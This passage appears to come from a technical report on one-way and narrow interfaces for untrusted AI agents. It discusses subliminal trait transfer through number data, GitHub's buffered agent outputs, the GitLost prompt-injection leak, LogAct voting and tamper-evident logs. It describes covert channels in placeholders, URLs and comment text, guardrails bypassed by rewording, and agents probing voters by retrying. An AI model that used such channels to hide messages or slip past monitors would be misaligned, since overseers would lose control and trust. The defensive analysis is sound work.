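Single digits passed on most animal preferences more strongly than three-digit numbers did, although the researchers had also expected a smaller range of numbers to weaken the effect. A reply of ten single digits can carry about 33 bits, compared with about 100 for ten numbers up to 999. But 10,000 of the single-digit replies can carry about 330,000 bits, so a limit on each message does little when training combines thousands of them.

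Shuffling the numbers doesn't reliably block the trait either. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling numbers across replies sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in a reply. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, but in OLMo only 5% to 36% did.

Choosing which numbers a model learns from can be enough to change its traits. In preliminary work, Long and Paulo (2026, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*) used uniformly random numbers, with no teacher model, and shifted a model's favourite animal by leaving selected numbers out of what it learned to predict. An untrusted program that decides which log entries to keep for training could therefore influence the next model without writing any entries.

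Auditing the entries separately from the rest of the training data has another weakness. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some harmful data does little until developers mix it with clean data.

### What the receiver does with a number

When the bug-fixing agent sends the number 212, the repair tool looks up line 212 and makes the repair. The repair may do harm, but the messages don't change the tool's own code, so the tool can't acquire the agent's preferences. If a developer instead trains a model to produce the same messages, each one slightly changes that model's behavior, including on subjects unrelated to line numbers.

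The format is equally strict in both cases, so an overseer can't tell from the format alone whether a message is safe. The overseer also has to know everything that will ever receive the message, including a training run that someone starts two years later.

A model that reads numbers without training on them, like the privileged model in Jacob and colleagues' type-directed design, falls somewhere in between. The owl experiment doesn't show a danger for that model, because its weights don't change. The question is still open, though, because Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, cite a report of subliminal learning in conversations between agents.

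### A rule for reusing logs

Developers should therefore treat an untrusted model's output as untrusted training data, even if every message passed its checks. They should label each log entry with the model that wrote it and keep that label in any dataset made from the log. They should not use an entry to train any model they intend to trust more than the one that wrote it. People can still read and search the log, and ordinary programs can act on it.

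The agent's own successor and any monitor built from the same base model are likely to be the most exposed, because they share a starting point with the agent. The data also builds up quickly. If 100 bug-fixing agents each send ten messages a day, they produce 10,000 in ten days, as many examples as van der Weijden and colleagues used to train a student.

The rule has to cover scores as well as messages. Askin and colleagues had student models write their own text while a misaligned teacher supplied only the likelihood of each word. The misalignment passed to the students more strongly than when they trained on text the teacher had written. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a trait passing only through the scores a judge gave to a student's attempts. An untrusted model therefore shouldn't grade the work that a trusted model learns from.

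Following this rule could be expensive. Askin and colleagues describe training on other models' output as standard in development, and an agent's log is especially attractive because it contains real bugs from the company's own code. The company would instead have to pay programmers to write examples or generate them with a model it already trusts, which may be less capable. None of these studies measures how much worse the resulting models would be. Labels also don't help with text from the public internet, where developers often can't tell which model wrote something.

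A developer who has already trained a model on a suspect log may be able to repair some of the damage. Askin and colleagues found that further training on good examples, or with an aligned teacher, restored good behaviour, even when the new examples came from a different kind of task. But they measured openly harmful answers, so their result is weaker evidence about a model that behaves well during tests and pursues other aims later.

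## GitHub's buffered outputs for coding agents

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a system for running coding agents that can request changes to a project but cannot make them. While an agent works, it can only read the project on GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code. A small program writes the agent's requests to a file, and a separate job acts on them after the agent has finished. Of the systems in everyday use, this one comes closest to a narrow one-way interface, because it combines typed messages, a stored record and delayed execution. But its messages are much less narrow, since many contain free text, and in July 2026 researchers used a permitted comment to leak private content.

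A project's maintainers write what they want in plain English, such as "read each new bug report and suggest a label". A compiler turns these instructions into jobs for GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs when something happens in a repository (a project's store of code). GitHub offered a preview of the system in February 2026. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company opened it to every repository on github.com on October 28.

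GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) explains the reasons for the design. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools.) An agent that may never change anything can only give advice. If a person has to approve every change, work piles up. If the agent can make changes directly, a malicious bug report can trick it into harming the project. As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent request changes, which automatic checks later accept or reject. Version 1.29.8, from October 2026, is a working draft, so the details may change.

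### One request from start to finish

Suppose a bug-fixing agent runs every night, and its maintainers let it create up to three issues, which are GitHub's entries for reporting bugs and discussing work. The agent finds a crash and sends this request:

```
{
  "type": "create_issue",
  "title": "Login page crashes when the name is empty",
  "body": "@maria The fault is on line 212. See https://example.com/log",
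  "labels": ["bug"],
  "temporary_id": "aw_login1"
}
```

The request then goes through seven steps:

1. The gateway, a program in its own container beside the agent, checks the format. The title and body must be text, and the request may not contain unknown fields.
2. The gateway adds the request to a file as a new line and replies "success". No issue exists yet.
3. The agent finishes its other work and exits. Its job uploads the file to GitHub's storage.
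4. A second model reads the stored requests and looks for leaked passwords and malicious code, as GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes. If it reports a threat, the run ends and nothing in the project changes.
5. A job with permission to write issues downloads the file, checks the format again and counts the requests. One issue is within the limit of three.
6. The same job cleans the text. It disables `@maria` unless the maintainers have allowed that name, so Maria gets no notification. If they have listed permitted websites and example.com isn't one of them, the job replaces the link with a notice.
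7. The job confirms that the agent may write to this repository, creates the issue and adds a footer with a link to the run. GitHub gives the issue a number, say 57.

The cleaning step also removes comments that would be invisible on the finished page and neutralizes commands at the start of the text, such as `/close`, that another program might run.

The gateway's "success" means only that it has stored the request, much like an acknowledgement from the proxy beside a data diode. An agent can find out which formats the gateway rejects and try again, but it can't probe the later checks this way because they run after it has exited. A later run of the agent could still read the project and see which requests succeeded.

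GitHub requires the requests to travel between the jobs as a stored file and forbids sending them over a network connection or through a shared folder, because its storage makes tampering evident, keeps an audit log and controls access. The gateway only adds lines to the file, but the write job still treats the contents as "agent-controlled". It passes on only the fields that the format declares, and takes sensitive details, such as which version of the code a change applies to, from trusted steps instead.

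GitHub's design is in one respect weaker than a guard between classified networks, which rebuilds a file in one component and verifies it in another. GitHub's write job cleans and checks the agent's output while it holds permission to change the project, so an attacker who found a serious flaw in the cleaning code might gain that permission.

### Referring to an issue before it exists

A program that uses GitHub directly gets a new issue's number as soon as it creates the issue, but the agent exits before GitHub assigns number 57. The agent therefore makes up a placeholder, `aw_login1`. To add two smaller tasks under the login issue, it sends two more requests that name `aw_login1` as their parent. The write job creates the login issue, records that `aw_login1` stands for 57, and uses the real number from then on.

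This works like chained requests in the programming language E, except that the agent never receives the answer. If an agent uses one placeholder for two different things, the job rejects the reuse as ambiguous.

The agent could also hide a message in a placeholder, because it chooses the three to eight letters or digits that follow `aw_`. Those characters can carry almost 48 bits, compared with 26 for the entire three-field repair message. The job replaces the placeholder before publishing the text, so a stranger who reads the issue sees only the number 57, but someone with access to the stored file could still read the original.

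Placeholders, like E's chained requests, can't help when the agent's next step depends on the result. If the agent asks for the label "crash" and the project has no such label, the job can't create the issue, and the agent is no longer running to choose another label. The agent also can't wait for Maria's reply before deciding how to fix the bug. A later run has to take over. GitHub provides message types for reporting missing tools or data, so that people can find out why an agent did nothing.

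### Limits, permissions and previews

GitHub counts each type of operation separately. If the agent asks for four issues when the limit is three, the write job creates none of them, because carrying out part of a plan could leave the project in an inconsistent state. One extra request can therefore waste a whole night's work, and an attacker who persuades the agent to report a fourth, imaginary bug can suppress three real reports. Other failures do less damage. For example, if one request has a bad format, the rest can still go ahead.

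The limits apply to each run, so a stranger who can trigger the workflow repeatedly gets a new allowance each time. They also restrict the number of messages much more than the amount of information. The cleaning step shortens text only when it exceeds 524,288 characters. Even if the agent used only 26 letters and a space, a text of that length could carry about 2.5 million bits, enough for more than 4,800 encryption keys of 512 bits each.

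The specification requires every write job to have the smallest set of permissions that works, and recommends separate jobs for different operations. A job that creates issues needs permission to write issues but not to change code. A job that creates pull requests, GitHub's term for proposed code changes, needs permission to write both code and pull requests. Maintainers can also give an operation its own access token. If an attacker finds a flaw in the code that posts comments, a token that works only for issues and comments won't let them start other programs.

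The specification lists 45 types of message, and maintainers choose which ones an agent can use. If they choose none, the compiler allows one new issue per run and marks it with the workflow's name. Some other types are much more powerful. One merges a pull request into the project, another starts a different workflow, and another assigns an issue to a second agent. An overseer who allows either of the last two must also find out what the other workflow or agent can do.

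Agents can normally write only to their own repository, but the draft is inconsistent about this default. Its security rules require the job to refuse requests for other repositories if maintainers haven't listed any, while its description of the setting treats an empty list as no restriction. Anyone who relies on the default should test it first.

Maintainers can also turn on a preview mode, which shows the full text of every request without carrying it out. They can do this for one type of operation and leave the others running normally. GitHub recommends it for testing new workflows. A good preview is limited evidence about later runs, because the agent may read different material and make different requests. Rojas reports that maintainers can also have a person approve the actual requests, by requiring review of a run before any write job starts.

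Delaying execution also means the project may change in the meantime. Suppose an agent reviews a pull request and finds no faults, but the programmer adds a dangerous line before the write job posts the review. GitHub attaches the review to the version the agent read, so the review doesn't appear to approve the new line.

### Where the design bends

The agent can read far more than it can write. It can search the code, open issues and read strangers' comments, and maintainers can let it use selected websites, for example to download software packages. A firewall checks each request against the list of permitted sites, but the agent can encode information in the rest of the web address, where the site's owner can read it.

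The agent also has to communicate with its model, which typically runs on another company's servers, so whatever the model reads normally leaves the machine. GitHub sends these calls through a proxy so that the agent never holds the password for the model service. GitHub warns that the proxy isn't a barrier against other code in the agent's container, so a script that the agent writes could use it too. GitHub leaves covert channels out of its threat model.

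Complete mediation also depends on the configuration. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover workflows with direct write permission or jobs that maintainers add themselves. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, workflows run by default in a strict mode, which prevents the agent from having write permission when the workflow is compiled. The remaining risk is that someone turns strict mode off to make a difficult workflow run.

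#### Collecting the agent's code

Unlike simpler messages, pull requests require a program that holds a GitHub token to collect the agent's code changes from the folder where the agent worked. The agent could plant a second folder there with settings that point to a different project or name a command for the program to run. This would make the program a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing records.

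As a defence, GitHub checks a list of folders fixed before the agent started and reads the settings only with a command that can't start other programs. According to the specification, a false setting could still make the program collect changes from the wrong folder. The three-field repair message avoids this problem because the repair tool never has to open the agent's files.

#### Paths back to the agent

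A feature called steering, which is off by default, lets people correct an agent while it works. Before the agent starts, a trusted job creates an issue for that run. The agent can then read comments on the issue that contain the word "steer". This could save a run in which the agent has misunderstood its task, but it also lets the agent receive replies and gives anyone who can write those comments a way to influence it.

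Agents can also keep notes between runs in a GitHub comment. A trusted step copies the notes into files before the agent starts, the agent edits the files, and the write job updates the comment afterwards. If a malicious bug report gets an instruction into these notes, it will still be there on the next run. GitHub limits each file to 16 kilobytes and the total to 48, and the screening model also reads the files.

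GitHub protects a separate store for saved data more strongly. It gives each run one of four levels of trust, depending on whose material the run may read, and keeps a separate copy of the data for each level. A run that reads strangers' issues can use data from a more trusted run, but the more trusted run never uses data written by the less trusted one.

#### A model as the screener

The screening model reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so it is also vulnerable to prompt injection. By default, it runs on the same AI engine as the agent, so if the agent's model has its own aims, the screening model might share them and be unreliable. Maintainers can add ordinary programs that search for passwords or known security flaws.

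If the screening model wrongly passes a request, the damage is limited because the model can only answer pass or fail. It can't add an operation or raise a limit, and the write job still runs its own checks. But those checks don't assess what the text means, so the model's verdict may be the only automatic protection against leaking a secret written in ordinary prose.

### Adoption, cost and delay

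GitHub has released few figures on the system's performance. Rojas reports that the company had given no adoption numbers since the general release. When GitHub (2026) announced the public preview in June, it quoted satisfied customers, including the car retailer Carvana and the British shop chain Marks & Spencer. The Marks & Spencer executive said that work that once took engineers hours now takes minutes. This testimonial has no measurements to support it, and it doesn't separate the benefit of using an agent from any usefulness lost by restricting it.

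By default, GitHub stops a run once it has used $10 worth of AI credits. The specification excludes performance benchmarks and doesn't report how many requests the checks reject. Those figures would show how often the restrictions block honest work, and GitHub could probably collect them from its own logs.

The design imposes a minimum delay because no request takes effect until the agent has exited. If an agent finds an urgent bug ten minutes into an hour-long run, the issue appears at least 50 minutes later. This hardly matters for overnight documentation fixes, but it would for an agent that had to stop a faulty release.

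### The GitLost leak

In July 2026 Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack in which a GitHub agent published private content. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), Noma tested a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow then read the issue and posted a comment in reply. The agent could also read other repositories in the same organisation, public and private.

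The researchers opened a public issue that looked like a routine request from a colleague but also asked for a file from a private repository. The agent included the file's contents in its reply, which the write job posted publicly. The file was only a short project description, and Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories. But the same method could have published anything the agent could read.

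GitHub had guardrails against this kind of attack, but the researchers got past them by trying different wordings. Reports disagree about which guardrail failed. Expert Insights describes a failure of the agent's refusal to follow the instruction, while mcp.directory's *GitLost* describes a failure of the separate screening job. Both guardrails rely on a model's judgement of text, so neither is guaranteed to work.

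The interface's stricter limits worked. The published configuration, as mcp.directory shows, gave the agent read-only access and let it request only one kind of change, a comment, so it couldn't have altered the private repository. The agent sent a correctly formatted request, and the write job posted one comment on the issue. The record also survived, and Noma published it with the disclosure.

The narrow interface failed because the body of a comment can hold any text. The configuration limited which operations the agent could request but didn't stop it from including text from a private file. The delay before posting didn't help either, because nobody was required to read the comment first.

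#### Explanations of the leak

In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, blames a mismatch between the agent's permission to read across the whole organisation and its intake of text from strangers. Levi adds that the comment gave the agent a way to publish, and calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

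Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* used the same term for an earlier leak through a GitHub tool for agents. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had shown that a malicious public issue could make an agent reveal private information about its user. That agent could submit pull requests directly. GitHub's newer system puts a checkpoint between the agent and anything it publishes, but private information can still leak if the checkpoint accepts free text.

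Several developers replied that Noma had caused the problem itself. The workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository, and the researchers had added a token with access to private ones. GitHub's documentation already advised giving agents access to as few repositories as possible. One critic compared the setup to running strangers' code in a job that holds secrets.

The developers are right about the configuration. Noma had to create the dangerous condition to demonstrate its consequences, but other organisations may well create it by accident because, as mcp.directory argues, one token for a whole organisation is more convenient than a separate token for each repository. It's unknown how many organisations combine such a token with a workflow that reads public issues, so it's hard to say how common the danger is.

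#### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it and proposed a documentation warning about sharing access between repositories. Shortly after the disclosure, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had neither changed the code nor added the warning. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a later commentary by the data security vendor Kiteworks, reports that GitHub did update its documentation but that Noma considers the design flaw still open.

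The October specification lists the exposure of private data in public places as a threat. By default, it limits what private workflows can send to public places, and strict mode stops maintainers from turning the limit off. The specification doesn't mention GitLost, and the limit might not have prevented it, because Noma's workflow belonged to a public repository.

#### What would have stopped it

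The simplest protection is a token that works only for the public repository. The agent could still have obeyed the malicious issue, but it would have had no private file to copy. But an agent often needs other repositories to do its job. For example, it may not be able to explain a bug in a public program without reading the private library that causes it.

A rule that follows the data would let the agent read both, but once the agent had opened a private file, the write job would not post the agent's text in public. A guard could apply the same cautious rule to an agent that reads secret files. In either case, even a harmless answer would need a person's approval.

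Maintainers could also replace the comment with a choice from a fixed list. If the agent had to pick one of eight labels for each issue, an attacker could get at most 3 bits out of each run, less than one letter of the private file. The agent could still sort bug reports, but it could no longer answer the people who wrote them.

Requiring a reviewer would preserve the answers, but a person would have to spend time on every run and recognise the private text. In Noma's test, that text was a few ordinary words describing a project, in a reply to what looked like a colleague's question. A reviewer who had never seen the private repository might well have approved the reply.

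## Agents run from an append-only log

GitHub's agent has to exit before any of its requests take effect. LogAct, a system built at Meta (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, *LogAct*, 2026), checks each action while the agent is still working and then returns the result, so the agent can decide what to do next. Each proposed action first goes into an append-only log, where other programs vote on it. The action runs only after the log contains a decision to allow it.

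### One action's passage through the log

LogAct splits an agent into four kinds of program. The driver queries the language model and logs the actions the model proposes. Voters judge each proposal, the decider counts their votes, and the executor carries out what the decider approves. Each program can add and read only certain types of log entry.

| Entry | Who adds it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
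| Mail (requests and other messages) | Users and other agents | Driver |
| Model output | Driver | Driver, optionally voters |
| Intention (a proposed action) | Driver | Voters |
| Vote | Voters | Decider, optionally voters |
| Commit | Decider | Executor |
| Abort | Decider | Driver |
| Result | Executor | Driver |
| Policy | Administrators | Everyone |

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete build files that are more than 30 days old:

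1. The request enters the log as mail, and the driver passes it to the model.
2. The model writes a script that deletes everything in the build folder. The driver logs the script as an intention.
3. A voter's rules require such scripts to check each file's age. It votes against the script.
4. The decider logs an abort, so the script never runs. The driver tells the model that the action failed to get approval.
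5. The model writes a second script that checks the dates. The voter approves it, and the decider logs a commit.
6. The executor runs the script and logs "214 files deleted". The driver gives this result to the model.

A policy entry sets which votes the decider needs. The entry can require a vote from one particular voter, from both of two voters, from either of two, or from no one. Only administrators can add policy entries, since a change to "no votes" would switch off the check.

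The types control who can write an entry but not what it contains. An intention can be a program of any length, and mail can be any text, so anyone who can send mail can attempt a prompt injection. This makes LogAct's interface much wider than the bug-fixing agent's three fields.

### A safe log and a true log

Balakrishnan and colleagues distinguish between a safe log and a consistent one. A safe log contains only approved actions that follow the administrator's rules when executed faithfully. A log is consistent if it matches the world, meaning that the executor did what the log contains.

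Let *I*₁, *I*₂, …, *I*ₙ be the approved actions in order, and let *E*₀ be the initial state of the files and services that the agent can change. The log is consistent if, for every *k*, the actual state *E*ₖ is what the first *k* actions would produce from *E*₀. It is safe if every state those actions would produce satisfies a set of rules, *S*.

In practice, voters enforce an approximation of *S*. An administrator may want the agent to keep every file that a customer needs, but the voter's rule might protect only files opened in the past month, which would leave out a tax record that its owner opens once a year. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe three things that can happen when voters approve a harmful action.

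In the mildest case, the action damages something outside the agent. The tax record is gone, but the log correctly records which script deleted it and which voter approved the script. Balakrishnan and colleagues expect most failures to be like this, but acknowledge that very bad rules could let an agent delete a company's whole production system.

An approved action can also change the executor so that it falsely reports later actions. For example, it might log "backup complete" without making a backup. The log still contains only actions that the voters' rules allow, but it no longer matches what happened. An overseer can discover this by checking whether the backup exists.

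The worst case is an action that alters the voters or the decider. If it replaces a voter with a program that approves everything, the log may stay accurate while nothing restrains the agent.

To prevent this, LogAct's design puts the voters and decider on separate infrastructure that the executor can't reach, and lets only voters add votes. The tests used weaker separation. The voters and decider ran as separate processes from the executor, but the driver ran alongside it. An executor that took over the driver could submit its own proposals, although they would still need approval.

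If every intention had to use the narrower format of the bug-fixing agent's three-field repairs, an approved action couldn't contain code for rewriting the executor or a voter. It could still delete the password check, which is the mildest case.

The world can also change between the vote and the action. Suppose a voter approves a £100 payment because the account holds £100, but another program spends the money before the executor acts. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore advise voters to judge the proposed code rather than the current state. The voter could require the script to check the balance and make the payment in one step, so that no other program can spend the money in between.

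### Results on AgentDojo

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the voters on an unnamed model from 2024 and, for comparison, ran a newer model without any defence.

| Setup | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no defence | 81.4% | 48.2% | 6.7 seconds |
| Older model, voter with fixed rules | 49.5% | 1.4% | 10.6 seconds |
| Older model, rules plus a model that can overrule them | 78.4% | 1.4% | 12.2 seconds |
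| Newer model, no defence | 91.8% | 0% | 13.3 seconds |

The rules blocked many legitimate actions. Adding a language model as a second voter recovered most of the lost work, because the decider then approved an action if either voter did. The system consulted the model only when the rules rejected an action, so it used just 13% more tokens than with no defence.

However, the second voter could only make the system more permissive. If the rules passed a harmful action, the model never checked it. To use a model as extra protection, an overseer would have to require both voters to approve each action, which the AgentDojo experiment didn't test.

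The attacks that still succeeded needed only a reply from the agent, not an action, so there was no intention to vote on. An attacker who wants to mislead the user, as an oracle might, can therefore avoid the voters.

The low attack rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. Balakrishnan and colleagues created the rules by having a language model study the older model's own runs on the benchmark, so the rules already suited the attacks they had to stop. A new attack might get past them. The newer model resisted every attack without help, but it came out after AgentDojo and may have been trained on it. The experiment shows that voting can protect a vulnerable model from known attacks, but not how much it would protect a current model from new ones.

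The overruling model could be vulnerable too. LogAct normally keeps such voters away from the environment, where files may contain hidden instructions. But this voter read the results of earlier actions in the log, which could include the attacker's text. AgentDojo's attacks target the agent, so a good score is weak evidence that the voter would resist an attack written to persuade it.

### The result that comes back

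LogAct's agent gets an answer to every proposal, so its log is a feedback loop rather than a one-way channel. This lets the agent run a test, read the error and try a different fix. An agent behind a data diode could do this only if everything it needed were on its own side of the diode.

The answers also help an agent trying to get round the voters. In the standard arrangement the driver reads aborts but not votes, so the model's input shows that an action failed but not why. The model can still change the script slightly and try again. Each decision reveals at most one bit, so ten attempts could in principle distinguish up to 1,024 possible sets of rules. An overseer could end the task after a few refusals, but this would also stop some honest agents that were correcting their mistakes.

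Timing could reveal more, because when the second voter is in use, a slow approval suggests that the rules rejected the action but the model approved it. The decider could hide this by releasing every decision after the same delay, but then every action would have to wait as long as the slowest decision takes.

The agent also can't propose its next action until it gets an answer about the last one. When the voters are programs, this adds a few seconds per task. If a person takes ten minutes to vote on each of 20 actions, the agent spends more than three hours waiting, and the wait may be longer if that person supervises other agents too.

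Logs can also carry information between agents. Balakrishnan and colleagues had six agents add type annotations to a large Python program, then added a supervisor model that read all their logs and sent them advice by mail. With the supervisor, the group finished 17% more files in the same time and used 41% fewer tokens, partly because the supervisor passed one agent's solutions to the others. The same route could spread a prompt injection from one agent's results to all six.

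### Making changes to the log visible

LogAct protects its log through permissions. None of its programs has a command for editing an old entry, but somebody who controls the underlying storage might still change one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs by how well they protect evidence. The weakest have no protection, followed by append-only logs and then logs that link their entries with hashes. The strongest also have digital signatures, which let an outsider check the log without trusting the system that produced it.

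A hash is a short value calculated from a piece of data. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that have the same hash. In a hash chain, each new value depends on the latest entry and the previous value:

*C*ᵢ = H(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two inputs are joined together.

In a toy version of this hash chain, the value starts at 0, and each new value is three times the previous one plus the new entry. The entries 4, 7 and 2 give the values 4, 19 and 59. If someone later changes the 7 to an 8, the values become 4, 20 and 62, and anyone who kept the 59 will see that the final value no longer matches. The toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing the first two entries to 5 and 4 also leads to 19 and then 59. A real hash function makes such substitutes infeasible to find.

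The chain can't expose a change to the log if the person who made it also controls every copy of the final value, because they can recalculate the whole chain. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), the log's operator signs each value, and the programs that submit entries pass these values to independent auditors. An auditor can later ask the operator to prove that the current log still includes everything an earlier value covered. Crosby and Wallach stress that these checks have to happen, because an operator who knows that nobody will check a value can alter the entries behind it without being caught.

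#### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

Checking a hash chain takes a lot of data. In a log of 80 million entries, proving that one entry is present means sending an average of 40 million hashes. Crosby and Wallach reduced this proof to about 3,100 bytes with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For four entries, the tree looks like this:

```
          root
         /    \
        g      h
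       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
      |   |  |   |
      X0  X1 X2  X3
```

The bottom hashes, *a* to *d*, come from the four entries. Hash *g* comes from *a* and *b*, *h* comes from *c* and *d*, and the root comes from *g* and *h*. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants proof that X2 is in the log. The operator sends X2 and two hashes, *d* and *g*. The auditor calculates *c* from X2, then *h* from *c* and *d*, then a root from *g* and *h*. If this root matches the one the auditor already has, X2 is in the log.

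Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for one entry in a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. With 32-byte hashes, that is at most 640 bytes.

Certificate Transparency uses these trees for public logs of website certificates. Its specification, *RFC 9162* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, also describes how to prove that a log has only grown. If the log above gains three more entries, the new root combines the old root with one hash covering the additions. An auditor who kept the old root needs only that hash to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. For a log of a million entries, this kind of proof needs at most 21 hashes.

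A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show a different one to each auditor. Each log would pass every check when checked on its own. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat the operator as a trusted party. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare the values they receive, or that the operator publish them where everyone gets the same ones.

### False entries and missing ones

Hashes cannot establish that an entry is true. If the executor deletes 300 files and logs "214 files deleted", the hashes will protect the wrong number. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious program can submit garbage. Their design ensures only that nobody can later hide or change it unnoticed. To learn how many files were deleted, an overseer needs another source, such as a separate program that counts the files before and after.

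The hashes also can't show that nothing happened outside the log. An approved script could leave a program running that sends out a file an hour later. The log would contain the script and its result, but no record of the file being sent.

Where the logging happens affects how likely such gaps are. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes between logging built into an agent's software and logging that intercepts messages at its boundary. Built-in logging can capture the agent's plans but depends on the software to report everything. A monitor at the boundary can catch messages the software never reported, though it may not reveal why the agent sent them. Balakrishnan and colleagues, who didn't have Claude Code's source code, used hooks that run before each of its actions. They rate the hooks' view of the agent's history as limited.

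Certificate Transparency's designers intend browsers to reject certificates that aren't in a log, which gives the companies that issue certificates a strong reason to log them. A bank could similarly refuse an agent's payment unless it came with proof that the log contained an approval, but the agent could still act unnoticed through any service that didn't ask for proof.

A log can also record every action and still omit a detail an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues show that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a company requires approval for every email to a customer but its log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the agent obeyed. Auditors also need a record of failed attempts, because an email looks different if the agent sent it only after the system had blocked an earlier version. LogAct would keep both the blocked proposal and the abort.

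Keeping good records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-linked records. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, stopped all 48 attacks in a selected set, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The speed result is more informative than the perfect score, because stopping 48 known attacks is weak evidence that Aegis would stop a determined attacker.

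Someone also has to examine the log. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark's pass-or-fail score can hide dangerous actions. For example, an agent might complete one customer's booking but delete another's, and a test that checks only the first booking would pass it.

### Restarting from the log

A log can also help people repair the damage after an agent crashes. Suppose LogAct approves a payment and the executor's machine fails before logging a result. The log contains a commit but doesn't show whether the money left the account, so if the executor tried again, it might pay twice.

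LogAct's executor therefore doesn't repeat the action when it restarts. Instead, it logs a special result to notify the driver of the restart. The model can then propose checking the account and, if necessary, making the payment. The voters review both proposals. It helps if the bank gives each payment a unique number and ignores duplicates, as the repair tool behind a data diode has to.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on an agent calculating checksums (short values for detecting changes) for 2,000 folders. They repeated the task until one run was unusually slow, stopped that agent after 1,184 folders and gave its log to a second agent. The second agent spent about half a minute reading the log, checking the existing output and finding the cause of the delay. It then processed the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. Repeating a checksum does no harm, so this was a fairly easy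 test of safety. The recovery agent also ran under the policy that requires no votes, so the trial doesn't show how voting would affect recovery.

Anthropic uses a log to recover agent sessions in a commercial service. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company originally kept the agent's control program, its working files and the record of its session in one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then moved the record outside the container, where a replacement control program can read it and continue from the last entry. It also moved passwords out of reach of the code that the model writes. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, because the model no longer has to wait for a container before it starts.

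L3M, a system from Amazon, keeps the agent's entire conversation in an append-only log that only the control program can write. The program logs each action before starting it, so after a crash the next process can read the log and work out what remains unfinished (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026, *L3M*). L3M also saves a file's old contents before the agent changes it, so a user can restore both the conversation and the files to an earlier point.

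This works only for changes L3M can reverse. It can restore a file on its own machine but can't recall a web request the agent has sent or code it has published. By default, a second model reviews actions that L3M can neither undo nor restrict in advance, such as running an arbitrary shell command. Publishing code to an approved location doesn't need this review, so an agent that can read a key and publish there could still leak the key permanently. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

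### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying a log means rebuilding the agent's state from the entries. This is difficult with language models because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) handles this by storing every answer from a model or tool. During a replay, its system, ActiveGraph, uses the stored answers instead of calling the model again. In a strict replay, it compares each new event with the original and stops at the first difference.

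ActiveGraph can also branch a run. Suppose an agent reads a web page at step 149 of 200 and leaks a file soon afterwards. An investigator can replay the first 148 steps without calling the model again, remove a suspicious sentence from the page and let the agent continue. If it no longer leaks the file, the sentence may have been the cause. The investigator should run the agent several times with and without the sentence, because the model may behave differently by chance. These runs should use a copy of the environment so that the experiment doesn't leak the file again.

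Nakajima demonstrates replay on a sample investment report with 671 events and 103 model calls. The answers to those calls were all recorded beforehand, and two runs produced identical logs. This confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't measure whether it helps people find real faults.

A successful replay can also prove less than it seems to. In ESAA, a design by dos Santos Filho (2026), agents can't write files themselves. They send proposals in a fixed format, and an ordinary program checks them, logs them and writes the files. The program then rebuilds its task list from the log and compares hashes to confirm that the list is correct.

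In the larger of two trials, four agents worked for about 15 hours on software for a clinic and had finished 31 of 50 tasks when dos Santos Filho examined the log. The hashes matched, which shows that the log supports marking a task "done" but not that the code works, because the hashes covered the list of tasks and not the finished software. To shorten the log, this trial also left out separate entries for writing files, on the grounds that a reader could infer them from the other events. An overseer investigating a changed file would have wanted those entries.

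The program rejected no proposals in either trial. This suggests that current models can follow the format, but the checks remain untested against an agent that tries to break the rules. The format added little overhead, an estimated 200 to 500 tokens per model call, and the clinic project's log was only about 15 kilobytes.

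## What the cases share, where they differ and what the pattern costs

All eight cases put a barrier or a check between a sender and whatever its messages affect. The table compares them as their designers normally set them up.

| Case | Direction | Messages | What checks them | When effects happen | What still gets through | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
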